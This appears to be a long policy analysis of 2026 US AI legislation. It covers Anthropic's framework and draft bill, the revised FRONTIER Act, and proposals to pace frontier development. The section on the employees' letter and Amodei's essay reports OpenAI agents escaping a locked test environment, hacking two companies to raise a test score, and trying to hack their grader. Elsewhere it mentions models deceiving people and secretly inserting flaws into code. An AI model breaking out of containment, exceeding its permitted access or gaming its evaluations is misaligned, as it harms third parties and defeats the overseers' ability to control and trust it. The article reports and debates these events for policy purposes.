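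Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, the version under consideration in early December no longer preempts stronger state laws. It still relies on independent verifiers and gives the government power to block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Dropping preemption removes the danger of a period with neither state nor federal rules, but companies would not get the single national system that OpenAI wanted. The change will test how much OpenAI's support depended on preemption.

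Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original bill, has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force, known as the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The companies may therefore choose auditors before Congress has decided what qualifications auditors need or what they must check.

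## Anthropic's 2026 framework and the draft bill it became

OpenAI's blueprint would leave developers to decide whether to release their models. In the same month, June 2026, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could overrule the developer. By October it was showing members of Congress a draft bill based on its proposal. Politico obtained the draft, and several supporters of AI regulation concluded that it would make dangerous models harder to stop.

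### Which developers and risks the framework covers

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) addressed the US federal government first but invited other governments to adapt the plan. The rules would cover developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta would qualify.

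The compute threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, so it would cover the Claude models that fall below California's threshold if they took more than 10^25 operations. The financial condition is also well designed because it would cover a laboratory that spends heavily but has few customers, which avoids the gap that King found in the FRONTIER Act.

The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. At least once a year, a government agency would review which developers the rules cover. Anthropic expected that dangerous models might become cheaper to train, and suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

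### What developers would have to disclose

Developers would publish a safety framework and certify to the agency every year that they follow it. They would also publish a system card whenever they released a model that was materially more capable than their earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards.

The main addition to the state laws of the time is a risk report, due at least every six months. It would cover all the models a company offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. For each of the four risks, the company would describe how harm could occur, what its models can do, which safeguards it has, and how much risk remains.

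Anthropic also proposed a standard for how much a company may leave out of its public report. Someone who reads only that report should reach about the same conclusion on the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. For example, a company could withhold the details of a failed biological weapons test, but not so much that a serious danger looked minor. Ordinary readers can't tell whether a company has met this standard, so Anthropic proposed that an outside evaluator with access to the full report make that judgment.

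The rules on incidents are weaker. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and Anthropic largely took its definition of an incident from California law. Under its own proposal, Anthropic would probably not have had to report the three security incidents it disclosed in July.

Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue. Anthropic did not propose a percentage, but even 0.1 percent of $50 billion in revenue would be $50 million, or 50 times California's maximum for a single violation. Developers would also have to secure their whole development environment, including the computers they use for training, and hire or assign people to try to break into it.

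The second half of the framework is about limiting the damage from an attack, whichever model the attacker used. Anthropic wanted governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for new outbreaks, stockpile protective equipment, and replace old software in critical infrastructure. Anthropic had fewer ideas for recovering from a loss of control, and acknowledged in its summary of the framework that this part needed much more work.

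### Independent evaluation and "evaluator shopping"

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start working regularly with at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and could question its staff. It would then publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, covering whether the reasoning was sound, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagreed about the level of risk. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information, but the developer generally could not stop it from publishing criticism.

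Anthropic recognised that developers would have a reason to choose the least demanding evaluator, a practice it called "evaluator shopping". It suggested that the government rate evaluators on qualities such as the rigour of their public reasoning. The government could then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes were high. Evaluators would find it easier to deliver bad news if their next contract did not depend on pleasing their current client. Anthropic also suggested licensing evaluators, requiring their staff to wait before taking jobs at AI companies, and paying evaluators from a common industry fund.

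Random assignment is probably the best of these ideas, but it needs a pool of good evaluators, and Anthropic admitted that no mature pool existed. Six months is very little time to build one. Anthropic therefore also wanted the government to develop its own evaluators, who might eventually replace the private ones.

The framework does not require an evaluator to examine every model before release. A company could release a dangerous model shortly after one review, and the evaluator might not report on it until the next.

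### The options for blocking a model

Anthropic was least certain about how to stop a dangerous model, so it offered legislators a set of options. In one approach, a government agency would look for four kinds of violation:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required system cards, risk reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
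4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines or bar the developer from deploying more models until it had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could also restrict access to models already in use. Penalizing the first three violations matters because a developer could otherwise avoid the rules by withholding information from its evaluator.

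Anthropic then listed ways to prevent abuse of these powers. Legislators could require the agency to sue for any remedy instead of imposing it directly. They could also let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own opinion of a model's risk. The agency would have to treat models of equal capability alike, and developers could challenge its decisions quickly in court.

This framework would allow for an agency that could halt a model the same day or one that had to win a lawsuit first. Anthropic said legislators could combine the options as they liked and begin with a lighter version. Anthropic was honest about the difficulty, but as a result its support for a "power to block" could refer to very different laws.

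The framework proposed that Congress override state rules only if the federal system was at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and only for the specific functions the federal system had taken over. States would keep their authority wherever the federal text was ambiguous. Obeying the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

### The June withdrawal and the claim of de facto licensing

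Anthropic had a practical reason to worry about government overreach. On June 12, 2026, it shut down access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Trump administration placed export controls on them. Fable 5 had been generally available for about a week. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt reported that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. The models became available again on July 1.

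R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of R Street criticised the intervention even though they expected readers to disagree with Anthropic's approach to regulation. Masnick pointed out that some venture capitalists who had accused President Biden of planning to shut down powerful models were now cheering Trump for doing it.

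An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, went further and described the result as licensing in practice. The June executive order is voluntary, but the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers that saw this have good reason to ask officials for approval before releasing a model.

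This account is convincing about the pressure on developers but less accurate about the law. A developer can still release a model without permission. In June the government used something closer to a power to block releases, with no published standards for when it would do so. This can make developers more cautious than a licence would, because they cannot know in advance what would satisfy the officials.

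In June, Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reports that when the company filed to sell shares to the public in October, it warned investors that its positions on AI policy could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action". It also warned that regulators had used its safety disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny. Given this history, Anthropic could sincerely want courts to supervise the government, and could also benefit commercially if they did.

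### What the draft bill would have done

On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft bill on Capitol Hill. The company confirmed this the same day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). In a statement reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" and that Congress should act on them.

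Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated research, the framework's fourth risk, would not be a reason to block a model.

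The draft took its threshold for the size of the harm from California law, which the framework had also followed. The requirement that the risk be imminent was a bigger change. Anthropic had suggested in the framework that an imminent danger might justify a temporary order before a court ruled, but under the draft the government would have to prove that the danger was imminent before it could block a model at all.

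The Commerce Department could not issue the order itself and would have to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C., according to 陈 (2026) in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an analysis for the Chinese business outlet Huxiu. According to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

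Under the draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft set no standards for evaluators and gave the department no authority to add any later. It also omitted the ratings, licences and random assignment that Anthropic's framework had proposed to stop developers from shopping for favourable evaluators.

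The draft would also bar other federal agencies and officials from suspending a model. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that it would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. Hashim adds that state legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. In return, federal law would require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents within 15 days.

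| | June framework | October draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A government agency, directly or through a court, as legislators choose | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| On what evidence | Missing reports, an inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | The department's own case that a large-scale harm is foreseeable and imminent |
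| How fast | At once, if legislators allow direct or temporary orders; otherwise after a lawsuit | The evaluator reports an imminent risk within 72 hours; the department then files a petition and the judge rules |
| Who checks the evaluators | The agency, through standards, ratings or licences | Evaluators certify themselves |
| What states can do | Act on anything that federal law does not expressly take over | Enforce child-safety and civil-rights laws, but not suspend models for catastrophic risk |

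### One model under both texts

Suppose a company that spends $2 billion a year on AI research has just started selling a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. An evaluator finds that the model can guide someone with a biology degree through making a dangerous virus, even with the company's filters on.

The framework would cover this company regardless of its revenue, because it passes the compute and spending tests. California's law would not count the model as a frontier model, because its compute, 3 × 10^25, is less than a third of the law's threshold.

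What the evaluator found would be a violation of the fourth kind. The agency could seek a fine, bar the company from deploying more models, and restrict access to this one if it judged the case extreme. If legislators had given the agency direct powers, it could act the day it confirmed the finding. If they had required it to go through the courts but allowed temporary orders, access could still stop at once, but would resume if the court did not uphold the order within a set period. If they had allowed only an ordinary lawsuit, customers could keep using the model until the judge ruled.

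If the draft bill covered the same company, the Commerce Department would have little trouble proving that the harm was large enough, since a virus could easily kill more than 50 people. Imminence would be harder to prove. If the evaluator thought an attacker would need a year of laboratory work, the company could argue that the danger was too far off. But an attacker who has already copied the instructions no longer needs the model, so a court that waited until the attack was close might act too late to prevent it.

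If the evaluator did consider the risk imminent, it would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the department. The department would then prepare its own case. If that took ten days and the court needed three weeks, the model could stay on sale for 34 days after the evaluator finished. A judge might move faster in an emergency but would not have to accept the evaluator's conclusion.

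The two texts differ even more if the company refuses to let the evaluator test the model properly. Under the framework, the agency could bar the company from deploying further models for that reason alone. Under the draft, the refusal would not be a ground for blocking, and the department would have less evidence of any danger that would justify blocking.

### What the critics objected to

Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, argued that the draft put Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety. He thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. He also objected that the Commerce Department could not set safety standards for models or evaluators as the technology changed, and that the states would lose much of their power to fill the gap. Only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules, which is especially awkward in a bill from Anthropic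 because the company had argued that AI advances much faster than Congress legislates.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected that without licences or standards, evaluators would compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft's ban on payments tied to results would not prevent this, because an evaluator could still lose its next contract over a harsh review.

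Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it directed judges to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. Judges might consider both anyway, but a company's lawyers could cite the law's instruction to weigh lost sales and inconvenience to users, and the government's lawyers would have no equivalent to cite.

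The critics did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in places. Hashim praised its security rules and its provisions on containment failures and automated AI research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He was unsure that it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

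The July version of the FRONTIER Act does better on blocking, since it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. The two bills were closer on preemption.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework's ideas in legislative language, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped for in law. He conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

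Cimino defended court approval as a safeguard against abuse. He compared it to the emergency powers governments already use against dangerous workplaces and chemicals, and agreed that the standard should not be so high that officials could never use the power. He was also willing to reconsider the harm threshold, which Anthropic had taken from California.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the workplace comparison counted against Anthropic. US officials can ask a court for a temporary order against an imminently dangerous workplace without first notifying the employer, so a court can act before the case is fully argued. He wanted the same sequence for AI models, with a quick court challenge afterwards. This sequence is reasonable because some AI accidents may be irreversible, whereas a court can end a wrongful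 suspension, although the company will lose money and its customers will lose time in the meantime.

Mowshowitz also considered the harm threshold too high. 陈 notes that no publicly disclosed AI safety incident would have met it. A law on catastrophes should seldom apply, so this alone does not prove the threshold wrong. But a model that repeatedly broke into companies' systems and caused $900 million in damage would still fall below it, even if the pattern suggested worse to come.

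Cimino said the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls, but the text barred other agencies and officials from suspending a model. If he was right, the government could have repeated its June action against Fable 5, and the draft would have given Anthropic less protection than its critics supposed. A broader reading of the bar by a court would have removed the power that officials had used in June. Congress would need to make the scope of the bar explicit in any revised text.

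### Amodei's account of the draft

Amodei first responded in October, in a long reply to Calvin. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but argued that its overall record included many sacrifices for safety, such as adopting strong biological safeguards and supporting SB 53.

He gave a fuller account on December 7. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said that he had not read the draft himself, that its preemption language was too broad, and that his team should not have packaged the language as what looked like a complete bill. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), which includes a Chinese translation of the whole statement, adds that he took responsibility for these mistakes. He contrasted his handling of the draft with his work on SB 1047 in 2024, when he spent weeks studying the bill and wrote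 several alternatives himself. He said he would have read every word of the new draft twice if Anthropic had been making a serious push to pass it.

This explanation is plausible, but it fits poorly with what Anthropic said in October. Its spokesperson presented the bill then as a set of policies for Congress to enact, while Amodei later described it as a small part of a longer process and not even a first draft of a complete law. Congressional offices would have had good reason to treat the text as Anthropic's position, whether or not Amodei had read it. He also maintained that Anthropic had always advocated exactly what it proposed in public, but his own admission about preemption is a clear exception.

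He made a better argument for involving the courts. He thought an agency with unlimited power to block models might never develop a rigorous process and might approve too much. An agency that has to explain its decisions to a judge must gather evidence and apply consistent standards, so a law that looks more lenient could be stricter in practice. But a judge could impose the same discipline by reviewing a temporary suspension a few days after it began. His argument therefore supports judicial review but doesn't justify requiring that the model stay on sale until the review ends.

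Amodei also described Anthropic as the first large AI company to support mandatory testing with a real power to block releases. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI on this in 2026, but Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency three years earlier, and Microsoft had supported one too.

Amodei did not commit Anthropic to writing another bill. He thought an informal framework might work better because different members of Congress could use parts of it in their own legislation. Anthropic would then support state and federal bills or try to amend them, depending on how well they matched its principles. By then, those principles included a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement and federal rules that serve mainly as a minimum for the states, neither of which was in the leaked draft.

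## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

Until mid-2026, AI companies mostly asked for rules to come sooner. In the second half of the year, some of their leaders and more than a thousand of their employees also asked for help slowing AI development. They expected AI to do more and more of the work of building its successors, which would leave less time for safety research and legislation. By November, Amodei wanted a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

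### The employees' letter

OpenAI's security failure that summer made the idea of slowing development more urgent. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

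A week later, on July 28, employees of several frontier companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 signers and names Amodei, Anthropic's Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence.

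Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. But the letter asks governments to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to begin one, so a company could endorse it without changing its plans.

The companies have a good reason to want governments involved. Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither competed. If Anthropic and OpenAI both wait three months, neither falls behind, but if only Anthropic waits, it may lose its lead and many of its customers, and the world gets the more dangerous model anyway.

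Some readers of the letter were less sure about the danger. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but argues that it is less clear how much this would speed up AI development or create severe risks. It still favours preparing, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to badly designed measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

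It is also unclear whether the government would need a new law. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the government could already require US companies to slow down with almost no preparation. One of its readers replied that no statute gives anyone this power. The June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that officials can act quickly under existing law, but they used export controls, which govern who may access a model. It is doubtful that these controls would let officials decide how a company uses its own model in its research.

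### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI progress to slow immediately. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This was his own judgement, and he gave no calculation to support it.

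His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, continuing access close to an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess how the company trains its models as well as how the finished models behave.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
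3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying them.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and had begun working with evaluators by November. Any agreement to slow down depends on embedded evaluators or something similar, because otherwise a company could promise to hold a model back but secretly use it. An evaluator who can see which models are running, and for whom, could catch this.

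Amodei also explained that he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much from them about preventing these behaviours. Current models show many of them, and he thought an extra year or two of research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. This explanation for his change of mind is reasonable, and it gives a standard for judging his later proposals.

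### The replies from rivals and the antitrust question

*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed with Amodei within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips most developers use to train their models, disagreed.

A formal agreement among competitors to slow development could be illegal, because US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that neither would train a new model before June, their customers would have to wait longer for better products and might pay more for the existing ones. A safety motive might not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a public safety defence from a society of engineers whose rules barred members from competing on price.

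Amodei therefore asked Washington for an antitrust waiver. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver or a law (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow down AI*). He said OpenAI had already begun writing safety cases before training runs it expected to significantly increase a model's capabilities.

The two men were mostly talking about different things. OpenAI can write a safety case without making an agreement with anyone. A shared limit on training is riskier, and the companies would probably need legal protection for it. Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the same limit on every developer, since each company would be obeying a law rather than making a deal with its competitors.

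### The White House accord

Parekh recalls that the government first called Amodei's essay a hoax. But on September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the meeting.

In the accord, these companies agreed to supervise themselves more closely through four layers of oversight, which include internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by the company's board. Amodei also says that the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine adds that the White House was considering making it binding.

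These measures concern how companies manage risk and would not necessarily slow their research. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The 2023 White House commitments also relied on companies to police themselves, but this time the government has at least set a December 31 deadline for hiring external auditors.

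### The five principles for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlined a US law based on five principles. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. The assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security. Anthropic's June framework had asked for risk reports every six months, so a company could have used a new model internally for months before reporting on it.
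- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would have to test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them. They would judge whether its safety practices were adequate and worked as the company described.
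- **A speed limit.** A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The fifth principle differs from ordinary testing because the government would decide in advance how much safety each level of capability requires. For example, it might bar developers from training a model that can carry out a whole research project alone until they can protect its weights from foreign intelligence services. Developers would then know, before reaching a level, what safety work it requires.

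Choosing the thresholds would be difficult. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls about whether a model is too dangerous, given the current state of risk assessment. He would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can measure computing power more easily than safety, although a cap would also slow harmless research. He still thinks the government should be able to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own products.

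As in Anthropic's June framework, companies would be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed the law. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and adds that lawsuits alone do not give companies the right incentives.

### How the waiting period would work

AI companies already use AI to filter training data and make their chips run more efficiently, which Amodei considers unremarkable. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without any human intervention or understanding. He calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and thinks no company should attempt it. His waiting period is meant to separate the two without classifying every research task.

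Suppose a company finishes training model B on March 1 and the law requires a 60-day wait. Until April 30, its researchers can use only the older model A to write code and design experiments for model C. Meanwhile, they can study B. If B secretly inserts flaws into the code it writes, they have two months to find out before any of that code ends up in C.

Model A remains useful during the wait, so research on C slows down but doesn't stop, and the total delay is smaller than the sum of the waiting periods. Lifland estimated the total delay with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, assuming the rule took effect in January 2027. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they depend on the forecasting model's assumption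 about how much AI speeds up research.

Even these estimates may be too high. Lifland assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement, but Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid the wait by making a large improvement through a series of small ones. Congress could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

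Amodei had said in September that an extra year or two would make a large difference. By Lifland's estimates, the initial waiting period would provide at most five months. Amodei would let a qualified government agency lengthen it substantially, and the capability thresholds could add more time, but the outline gives no figures. Most of the benefit he hoped for would therefore depend on decisions he left to others.

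### What Anthropic does voluntarily

Anthropic has started doing some of this without a law:

| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Every frontier company must admit them | Has begun working with embedded evaluators |
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days at first, and possibly much longer | 14 days, as an experiment |
| Training | Government can block it if safety lags behind capability | Postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January |
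| Release | Government can block dangerous models | Paused general release of new frontier models |

Eadicicco (2026) reported Anthropic's pause on releases in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Parekh says that the pause will last until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse, and that Anthropic calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

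The 14-day trial is at most a quarter as long as the wait Amodei recommends for everyone. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) interprets this difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its trial, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. The difference supports his argument for a law, because even a company that believes in waiting will wait for much less time if it acts alone.

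The trial is also narrower than the proposed law. Anthropic promises only that it will not itself use the new model for capabilities research. If Anthropic released the model during the 14 days, a competitor could use it to improve its own model. The pause on releases prevents this for now.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the trial so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes that the most dangerous capabilities are six Claude generations away, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would delay them by only 84 days, even if all capability research stopped during each wait. Lifland is less critical. He estimates that the trial, if continued, would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks, and he values it as practice for longer waits.

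Postponing the training run is probably a smaller sacrifice than it appears. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland used a model to estimate that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected a heavy cost, though other news may also have affected the price.

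The delay may do more good through the work Anthropic does in the meantime. Parekh reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, with more than 100 others following. Anthropic also said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These changes could make the next model safer even if it arrives only slightly later.

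### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but does not think an AI company should design its own regulation. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who said the agency could already enforce the law against AI companies more aggressively.

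Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to admit supervisors. He thinks voluntary evaluators are closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Pay is another problem. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earns $80,000 for similar work at the next desk will probably apply to Anthropic eventually, and may hesitate to offend a future employer.

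By November, Amodei was asking for a law requiring evaluators at every frontier company. That answers the first part of the objection but not the point about pay, though legislators could add the industry fund and the limits on changing jobs that Anthropic suggested in June.

David Sacks objects that the November plan is regulatory capture. He fears that strict rules will hurt smaller developers, which is almost the opposite of Karpf's fear that the companies will escape strict government control. Amodei's plan, like OpenAI's, would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

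The waiting period is hard to explain as an attempt to shut out competitors. If the law applied it only to models that advance the frontier, the leading company would have to wait most often, and its rivals could keep using their newest models to catch up. That suspicion is more reasonable for an agreed limit on the whole industry's progress, which would suit the leader much better because nobody could overtake it while the limit lasted.

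Political support also seems weaker than the first replies suggested. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine *National Review*, Terry (2026) wrote that the proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### China and the case for a full pause

If US companies slow down alone, Chinese companies may overtake them. Amodei says US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a delay of a few months would use up much of the lead. He would protect the lead with tighter export controls, and Mowshowitz says he supports three bills for this purpose (the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act). Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. But soon afterwards, Trump rejected calls to work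 with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, October 2026).

Other critics want to stop development completely. Häggström compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks a driver who cannot see the edge should stop. In September he took Amodei to be suggesting slowing to 50, and after the November essay he revised this to 85.

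Lifland offers a more detailed plan. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and convince China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, US companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks a pause would delay benefits such as cures for diseases. He also believes developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible.

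Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. If one or two years of extra research are enough, US companies might gain much of that time through modest delays and export controls. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than a lead of 6 to 12 months would allow, so he considers an agreement with China almost unavoidable. Nobody can reliably estimate the time needed. This uncertainty is a strong reason to start negotiating and developing verification methods now, since both would take time and be useful under either view.

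Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's broader strategy. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which competitors copy the leading company's safety practices. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leader, and that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety practices are still far from adequate, so he doubts that the example they set is worth speeding up the field.

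### The bills before Congress

By early December, Congress had the revised FRONTIER Act and two new proposals that were stronger than earlier ones. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence to release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. The Act would also revive Altman's 2023 proposal. But a release licence does not by itself prevent a company from using the model internally to build a stronger one, which is the danger the waiting period addresses.

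The SAFE AI Act is closer to Amodei's outline. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, published it as a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This answers Karpf's objection to evaluators who depend on the industry, although the government would still struggle to match industry salaries. The Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

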